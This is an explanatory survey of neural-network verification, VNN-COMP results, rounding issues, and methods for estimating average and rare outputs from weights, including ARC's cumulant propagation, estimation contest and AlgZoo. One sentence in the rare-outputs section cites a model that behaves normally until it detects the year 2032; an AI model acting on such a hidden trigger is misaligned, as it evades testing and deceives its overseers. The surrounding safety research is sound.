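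*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this barrier by relating a unit to its separate inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. In Bollig's network, x₁ is at most 10, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 10 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 10. Another way past the barrier is to bound several units jointly.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that joint relaxations have a barrier too. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed two units:

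u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. If both units are on, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either unit is off, its term is 1. The network therefore never outputs less than 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex region containing both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces (1, 1), but a method that passes a convex region from one layer to the next must include it, however carefully it treats the two units together. Mao and colleagues show that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that enclosing any fixed number of layers jointly does not eliminate them for networks in general.

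### Splitting when the bounds are too wide

Branch and bound combines these quickly computed bounds with the case-splitting of exact solvers. The program bounds the output over the whole input region. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It discards any half where the bound proves the property and splits the others again.

Bollig's other network, the one that only approximates the larger input, needs a single split. Suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 11 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Intervals give an upper limit of about 20.8 and linear bounds about 15.1, so neither is enough. Now split the unit h₃, which is on when x₁ is larger than x₂:

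| Case | Upper limit on the output from linear bounds |
|---|---|
| No split | 15.06 |
| h₃ off | 10.06 |
| h₃ on | 10.853 |

The output stays below 11 in both halves, which completes the proof, even though h₂ can still switch in the half where h₃ is on. If the limit were 10.5, the bound for that half would exceed it, and running the network at (10, 0), where that bound is largest, would show that the output does too.

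Each split also supplies an extra inequality, and the bounds are poor if the program doesn't use it. Suppose the tent map's second unit is off. Then T = 2x, which over the range from 0 to 1 still climbs to 2. The missing information is that the unit is off only when x ≤ 1/2. In this half, 1/2 − x is never negative, so adding any positive multiple β of it cannot make the formula too small:

T ≤ 2x + β(1/2 − x)

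With β = 2 the x cancels again and the limit is 1. β-CROWN searches for good multipliers the way α-CROWN searches for slopes, and again every allowed value gives a valid limit. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two with branch and bound on graphics processors, which can bound many subproblems at once.

A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Branch and bound on the units of a ReLU network is complete because, in the worst case, it fixes every unstable unit as on or off and so becomes an exact search through the patterns. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. Since the problem is NP-complete, researchers don't expect to find a method that always avoids such growth.

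Halving the input range instead of splitting the units tightens the bounds but may never make them exact. With plain intervals, the left half of the tent map gets the exact range of 0 to 1, but the right half gets −1 to 2. A piece of width w that starts at 1/2 has an upper limit of 1 + 2w, so enough halvings prove that the output stays below 1.1, but no finite number proves that it is at most 1. Halving is also practical only with few inputs. Mao and colleagues show that cutting the input region into suitable convex pieces, which need not be boxes, makes the bounds exact, and that joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-unit ones.

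### What the tools can settle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, in which thirteen tools ran on machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which for many of the image networks was 100 seconds. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the property. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a timeout costs nothing. On each benchmark, a set of related questions, the best tool's score becomes 100 and the others are scaled to match. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions:

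| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Questions solved | Of these, proofs | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it over two months.

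SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. Comparing its 544 proofs with the totals for tools that do split gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds. On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, and on a set of malware detectors it proved 120 of 121. The overall comparison probably makes splitting look more necessary than it is in ordinary use, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove.

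α,β-CROWN solved 93.8 percent of the questions and left 209 unsolved, 190 of them in five image benchmarks. The overall percentage flatters the field somewhat. Almost a third of all questions concern two sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each, and the winner solved every one of those. Without them it solved 91 percent.

In the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, α,β-CROWN also won, with 2,575 of 2,699 regular questions, or 95.4 percent. The lower percentage in 2026 doesn't mean that the tool got worse, since the regular track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. Benchmarks that appeared in both years give a better comparison:

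| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

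Only CIFAR-100 shows a clear gain. The test images are chosen at random, so differences of two or three questions could easily be due to chance. Three of the best tools now answer every ACAS Xu question within 116 seconds per question, so that benchmark no longer shows which of the best tools is better.

A network's size alone doesn't show how hard it is to verify. The winner handled every question about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but failed on more than a third of those about transformers with under 80,000. Part of the reason is that some of the VGGNet-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer questions were selected to be hard. Transformers also multiply values together and use smooth functions, and these operations are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU.

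Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network as one that gives the same outputs but has more unstable units, which create more work for the verifier. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of the benchmark's questions, while NNV solved fewer than half.

Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way, each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. One network classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent of all the test images the tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would alter the correct answer. The two figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent for another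 network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, so provable behaviour comes with a considerable loss of accuracy.

In 2026, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in a vision-transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those answers may be right, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Its designers had removed almost every property for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have lost few points or none. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

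### Rounding

The proofs so far treat every number as a real number. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding 1 + 1 first gives 16,777,218. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same network file can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

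*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound are sound only for an idealised network with exact arithmetic, so their proofs may not hold for the network people actually run, which rounds its numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the standard file formats also don't show which number types and optimisations the final program uses. Some tools check the program code itself, but they do not scale well to large networks, so practitioners have often gone back to verifying the idealised model or to ordinary testing.

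A proof carries over to the rounded network if its margin is larger than any shift rounding can cause. For example, if the output stays 0.1 below the limit and rounding can shift it by at most 0.001, the property still holds. But someone has to establish that maximum shift, which depends on the whole network. Each tent map doubles an error in its input, so ten copies in a row turn an error of one ten-millionth, about the precision of 32-bit numbers near 1, into about one ten-thousandth. PyRAT keeps its bounds sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

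When a network's output is very close to the limit, rounding can determine whether it breaks the property. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, and they scored the 2025 competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if its output broke the property exactly on the organisers' machine, while the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the exact rule with proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, although α,β-CROWN had reported counterexamples to 29 of the 200. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as errors and it came last. On a benchmark designed to catch unsound tools, all 30 proofs credited to two tools under the exact rule were also counted as errors.

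Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the stated conditions exactly, because a tolerance would enlarge the region being tested. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.

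This means two tools that give opposite answers can both score. That seems a reasonable way to run a contest, but it leaves open whether the property holds for the network somebody will actually use. Ladner and colleagues say that keeping the software fixed makes borderline results repeatable but cannot make them independent of it.

### What a proved property covers

Most of the proofs in these competitions concern small changes to particular inputs. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each colour value of a given image may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof covers every combination of such changes, far more images than anyone could test, but does not apply to a different photograph. It also shows only that the network's answer stays the same. Checking whether the original answer was right requires the label that a person gave the image.

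Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs with a clear physical meaning. The ACAS Xu properties apply to whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. In another benchmark, cersyve, the task is to determine whether safety conditions for a controlled system hold in every state within fixed limits. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all twelve questions, proving six properties and refuting six.

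For image recognition, people would most like to prove that the network recognises dogs as dogs. Bollig raises the objection that nobody can write down mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. He replies that other desirable properties can be written down, such as robustness and fairness. Fairness could mean, for example, that a network deciding on loans ignores certain personal characteristics.

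The reply is correct, but it answers a narrower question than the original one. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, even when that label is wrong. Robustness is also desirable only for changes that should not affect the answer. For larger changes, somebody again has to decide which pictures still show a dog.

Some benchmarks avoid part of this difficulty by using a second network to describe the inputs. In one, a network generates road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every scene the generator can produce within given settings. This is much closer to what an engineer wants to know than a statement about pixels. But the proof covers only scenes the generator can produce, so if it draws fog badly, the proved limit may not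 hold in real fog.

Proofs about language classifiers have a similar gap. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP take as input a list of 30 numbers that another model computed from each sentence. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the same correct answer throughout the box. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025) divide proving something about a complete system into several steps. Interactive theorem provers, programs that help people write and check proofs, can handle the reasoning about the system's surroundings. The slides give only question marks, not a method, for the step that connects a property of the real problem to one about the network's input numbers.

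## Estimating average and rare outputs from the weights

A verifier has to cover every input in a region. People often want to know something weaker, such as a network's average output or how often the output will exceed a limit. Answering such a question requires a probability distribution over the inputs, and an estimate with a small error is usually good enough.

The average output of stacked tent maps at gain 2 is easy to calculate at any depth. If the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the values stay uniformly distributed after every layer, so the average output is exactly 1/2. This calculation follows the distribution of values from layer to layer without tracking which input led to which value, so the number of linear pieces doesn't matter.

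A network's average output generally differs from its output for the average input, because its units' functions are nonlinear. Here, the first tent map turns the average input, 1/2, into 1, and the second turns that 1 into 0. Following only the average would therefore give 0, which is wrong.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results, which is called sampling or the Monte Carlo method. The typical error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the tent maps the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the typical error is about 0.03 with 100 runs and about 0.003 with 10,000. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. But sampling works for any network you can run, and a deeper network doesn't need more runs if its outputs have the same standard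 deviation.

Sampling is much worse at rare outputs. The output of the tent maps exceeds 0.999 in one run out of a thousand on average, so 100 runs have a 90 percent chance of never producing such an output, and the estimated probability is then zero.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

Few networks preserve the distribution of their inputs as neatly as the tent map, so a program usually has to approximate the distribution at each layer. The most common approximation is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is fixed by its mean and its variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

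average output of the unit = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the average output is 0.399.

A network with three units shows what the approximation does. Let the input x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

u₁ = ReLU(x)

u₂ = ReLU(−x)

output = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

Since u₁ + u₂ is the absolute value of x, the output is the amount by which |x| exceeds 1, and its true average is 0.167. To estimate that average layer by layer, we start with u₁ and u₂, which each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The input to the last unit, u₁ + u₂ − 1, therefore has mean −0.202. Its variance also depends on the covariance of u₁ and u₂, which measures how they vary together.

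| What the calculation keeps | Variance of the last sum | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.682 | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.363 | 0.153 |
| The exact distribution | 0.363 | 0.167 |

The first estimate is too high because it treats u₁ and u₂ as independent, although they are never on at the same time. Including the covariance removes most of the error. The rest comes from using a Gaussian, which is symmetric, to approximate the distribution of the absolute value of x, which has a long tail on only one side.

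### Why wide random layers are nearly Gaussian

A unit in a wide layer sums many terms. If the weights are random, no single term dominates and the terms are only weakly related, so by the central limit theorem their sum is close to Gaussian even when the individual terms are not. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use this to estimate the expected output of a particular network from its known weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feed-forward network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

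Much of the theory of very wide networks averages over random weights for a fixed input. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs then become exactly Gaussian, which describes a typical network. Wu and colleagues instead fix the weights and average over random inputs, so their answer is different for each network.

Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A version that stops there works as follows:

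1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Pass these numbers through the weights. The mean of each weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and a similar formula gives the covariances. This step is exact.
3. Pass them through the units. Treat the sums as Gaussian and use formulas like the one above to find each unit's mean and variance. For each pair of ReLU units, multiply the covariance by the probability that the first is on and by the probability that the second is on.
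4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer and read off the means at the output.

The covariance rule in step 3 is the first term of a longer series, and it is accurate only if the covariance is small. In the three-unit network it gives −0.25 instead of the true −0.159, and the final estimate falls to 0.088. In a random layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is about 1/√n, so the rule becomes more accurate as the layer gets wider. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink, so the method calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate calculation and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

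Higher-order cumulants describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, either in one unit or jointly across two or three. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ, but the tables that hold them grow quickly with K. With 256 units, the third-order table has about 17 million entries and the fourth-order table more than four billion. When K is three or more, Wu and colleagues store the largest table in compressed form, which makes the method about n times faster.

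### How it compares with sampling

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation needs only about n/ε² multiplications for random networks of a fixed depth when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers units with polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

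The tests used ReLU networks of width 256, with about 17 billion runs per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about ten.

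These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, cumulant propagation often does worse than sampling, although it did better with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the poorer running-time results mostly to a small share of the operations, which their program carries out inefficiently. That inefficiency seems fixable. Depth is a more serious limit, because they expect the method's mean squared error to grow like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't increase with depth.

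### Rare outputs

If an output is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that it exceeds 3 is about 1 in 740, and we can calculate this without ever observing such a value. The estimate is accurate only if the assumed shape of the tail is accurate, because a slightly lopsided distribution can have several times as many extreme values as a symmetric one with the same variance.

Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last layer of ReLU units with units that return 1 if their sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of such a unit is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave third-order cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 runs. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling with that many runs usually returns zero, and if one run does exceed 3, the estimate is far too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent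 for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It remained the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, and below that no method was much better than guessing zero.

Another method was to measure the mean and variance of the last sums from samples, then read the probability off a Gaussian. Most of its error came from ignoring the lopsidedness of the sums' distribution, which the third cumulants measure. Estimating these cumulants from samples helped, but calculating them from the weights worked better.

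Structure inside a network can make rare outputs even easier to estimate. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and colleagues work, gives the example of an alarm that sounds only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The alarm's probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. The difficulty is establishing that the conditions are independent.

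The organisation's interest in rare outputs comes from AI safety. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that a failure too rare to show up in tests can become much more likely when the inputs change, as with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd organised the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better estimation methods for random networks. Contestants wrote programs that took a network's weights and estimated the average output of each unit in the last layer within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers said they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

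The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and its best methods were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, helps explain why. It reports that third-order cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

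Some entries improved sampling by choosing the inputs carefully. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the effect of the input's length can be calculated exactly and only its direction needs sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same set of evenly spread directions for every network and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's plain sampling reference.

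Other entries used the cumulant calculation to correct a sample. In *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, Liston ran a batch of random inputs and compared the sample average with a calculated average at layer 22. The difference is a rough measure of how unrepresentative the batch is. The program carries this difference forward through the remaining layers and subtracts 60 percent of the result from the final sample average.

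Later layers indicate the final error better, but the calculated average becomes less accurate with depth. In one of Liston's tests, correcting at layer 24 removed 45 percent of the mean squared error when the program had a nearly exact average for that layer, but less than 2 percent when it had the calculated one. A learned correction to the calculated average made layer 22 usable.

The update in jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) describes a new cumulant method from Team Puffi that keeps only a small part of the fourth-order information. At depth 32, its error is 77 percent lower than the third-order method's, but still almost eight times that of sampling along evenly spread directions. The survey covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and many high-scoring contestants did not publish theirs. Two entries at the top of the ranking had errors too small for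 any published technique to explain, and they disappeared from the ranking in the final rescoring.

The first phase therefore went against the organisers' expectation, at least for narrow, deep networks, but it doesn't refute that expectation, because a contest shows only the best methods people found in time. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined covariance propagation and sampling, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the organisers do not seem to have published the final results by early December.

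### Trained networks: finding the second-largest number

All these results are for random weights. Training adjusts the weights together, so particular high-order relationships between units can become important. A method that keeps only the low-order cumulants may miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator extra information about which relationships to track and updating it at each training step, but nobody has yet made this work for trained networks in general.

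The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks for studying this problem. The best-studied ones are recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network reads the list one number per step and then scores every position, and the position with the highest score is its answer. The test lists consist of independent Gaussian numbers.

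| Units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | derived from the weights |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | largely explained |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | some groups of units explained |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. A version with whole-number weights, which the researchers built by hand, shows how two units can find it. After the first number, x₀, the units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). The first of these minus the second is always x₀, so the loops can recover x₀ and compare it with the next number, x₁. The units then hold

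h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first position's score is h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second position's score is the negative of that. The first position scores higher exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, so this version is always right.

The trained network's weights are less tidy. It has no biases, so its linear pieces are wedges that meet at (0, 0). On each wedge, the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In four of the six regions to check, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, runs through the other two. The coefficients there agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from x₀ = x₁.

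The network is wrong only between the two lines, in two thin slivers on opposite sides of (0, 0). Their angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians for a full circle. Since a pair of independent Gaussian numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Finding even a few errors by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

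### Why checking cases stops working

With four units and three numbers, there are already too many regions for a list of them to explain the network satisfactorily. The researchers instead found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. Their estimate of the network's accuracy was about as efficient as sampling, and they consider the network more or less understood. They also used the analysis to build by hand a version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

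The network with 16 units reads ten numbers, so unrolling it gives 160 copies of units and up to 2¹⁶⁰ on/off patterns. Most of these patterns never occur, but the number of regions still grows too quickly with the number of steps to check them all. Sampling would give an accurate estimate long before such a check finished.

A complete list of cases would explain little. The Alignment Research Center makes this precise by counting the bits of surprising information in an explanation. For the network with ten parameters, the count is 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four easy regions, and 22 for the close agreement in the other two. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to put into the weights, so the researchers consider the network fully understood. In a much deeper network, a case-by-case check would need far more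 bits than the weights contain.

They therefore looked for groups of units with a recognisable function in the 432-parameter network. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units, and their rules are approximately

next N₂ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄)

next N₄ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄)

where x is the number the network is reading. If the network reads 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair (N₂, N₄) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7) and then (1.2, 0). The sum of the two is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. N₂ is the previous maximum and N₄ is the amount by which the latest number exceeded it.

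Units 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Unit 7 approximately calculates the largest number so far minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third-latest. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. A hand-built network with 22 units calculates all ten maxima that leave out one number, and is right 99 percent of the time.

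The trained network has only 16 units, and most of the other eleven have many strong connections, so the researchers could not match them to units in the hand-built network. They also didn't work out how much error the approximations add. A reader reported in a comment that the running maximum and the running second-largest number closely predict the activity of four units if the formula also includes how long ago the maximum occurred. This did not explain the other units or how the network keeps track of the position.

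None of this work yet gives an estimate of the 95.3 percent accuracy that can compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has set producing such an estimate as an open challenge. A method could be right for one network by chance, so ARC suggests testing methods on many versions of the network with random noise added to the weights. In June 2026, one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

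### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center nevertheless conjectures that estimating from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* states it for networks with two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every choice of weights a piece of advice at most a constant factor longer than the weights. Given this advice and any tolerance ε, the estimator should take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfy

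average of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average of (variance over x)

where the outer averages are over random contexts. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have with 1/ε² runs. Without the contexts, the advice could simply contain the answer. With them, the same short advice has to help with a whole family of questions.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it works from the network's structure and never assumes that unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones. For example, suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs we check, out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ unless the advice included a structural reason to expect 1 on other inputs too.

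The main argument for the principle is that large deviations should have reasons. Suppose a circuit with 100 yes/no inputs seems likely to output 1 half the time but does so 49 percent of the time. Over 2¹⁰⁰ input combinations, the difference is far too large to be chance. Different parts of the circuit might share inputs, which the advice can include. Or only ten of the inputs might matter, leaving 1,024 combinations. Chance could easily produce the difference over so few, and the estimator can check them directly. In either case, the estimator should do no worse than sampling.

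This is an intuition, and nobody could prove the full principle as it stands because "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. The evidence comes from particular cases. The group reports methods that are competitive with sampling for wide random networks, for estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and for several other problems with random structure.

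Finding good advice from a network's finished weights may be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. A neural network could hide its structure in the same way. This doesn't contradict the principle, which requires only that good advice exists, because the advice could describe the unscrambled program. The group's answer is to record the structure as training creates it, but that doesn't help someone who has only the finished network.

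A stronger version of the conjecture claimed that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by a modest, logarithmic factor, and it is false. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite, whereas the conjectured estimator's squared errors would have a finite sum. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a finite sum is possible for several problems, including random logical formulas, but also gives a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The original principle, which requires only that the estimator match sampling, remains open.

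Recurrent networks, even with random weights, will probably be a harder test of this approach than the wide networks of Wu and colleagues. Each layer of a random feed-forward network has its own independent weights, while a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. The Alignment Research Center expects that this repetition can produce structure that would be far less likely in a feed-forward network. It believes that a method for random recurrent networks could be major progress towards the general case.

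## Networks with loops that settle: what the wiring decides

A recurrent network applies the same local rules repeatedly. The simplest outcome is a fixed point, a state that the rules leave unchanged. For some kinds of wiring, mathematicians can prove that a network must reach a fixed point, or that it has at most a certain number of them, without running it and sometimes without knowing its weights.

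### Counting the loops

The clearest results concern Boolean networks, in which every unit is either on (1) or off (0). A unit's local rule may be any Boolean function of its inputs, so networks of threshold units are a special case. Biologists use Boolean networks to model genes that switch each other on and off, and they often know which genes influence which before they know the exact rules. *Complexity of fixed point counting problems in Boolean Networks* (Bridoux, Durbec and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines what follows from the wiring alone. Fixed points are useful to count because they don't depend on the update schedule.

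The mathematician François Robert proved in 1980 that a Boolean network without loops has exactly one fixed point. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network from a positive feedback vertex set* (Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas, 2020) gives the full theorem, in which the network also reaches that fixed point within n steps from every starting state if all n units update together. At least one unit has no inputs, because otherwise we could follow the connections backwards for ever, which in a finite network means going round a loop. A unit without inputs has a constant rule, so it takes its final value at the first step. Units that depend only on such units reach their final values by the second step, and so on through the network.

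When a network has loops, the outcome depends on their signs. A connection is positive if switching on its source can only push the target towards on, and negative if it can only push the target towards off. In a threshold network, a connection's sign is the sign of its weight. A loop is positive if it has an even number of negative connections, as when two units inhibit each other. A change then comes back round in the same direction and reinforces itself. A loop with an odd number of negative connections, such as a unit that inhibits itself, is negative, and a change comes back reversed.

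Julio Aracena proved in 2008 how the signs limit the number of fixed points:

| Loops in the wiring | Number of fixed points |
|---|---|
| None | exactly one |
| Only negative | at most one |
| Only positive | at least one |
| Only negative, and every unit can influence every other | none |
| Only positive, and every unit can influence every other | at least two |

*Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (2013) points out that this splits Robert's theorem into two parts. A fixed point exists because there are no negative loops, and it is unique because there are no positive loops.

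The second half has a short proof. Suppose a network has two different fixed points, and pick a unit that is off in the first and on in the second. At least one of its inputs must also have changed, either from off to on through a positive connection or from on to off through a negative one. The same reasoning applies to that input, so we can keep tracing the changes backwards until we reach a unit we have already passed, which closes a loop. Each negative connection reverses the direction of the change, and the direction has to match where the loop closes, so the number of negative connections is even and the loop is positive.

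The same argument gives a more useful limit. If removing k particular units would break every positive loop, any two fixed points must differ in at least one of those units. Otherwise, the backward trace would lead to a positive loop that avoids them all. The k units have only 2ᵏ combinations of values, so the network has at most 2ᵏ fixed points. A network of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but if removing three units would break all its positive loops, it has at most eight fixed points.

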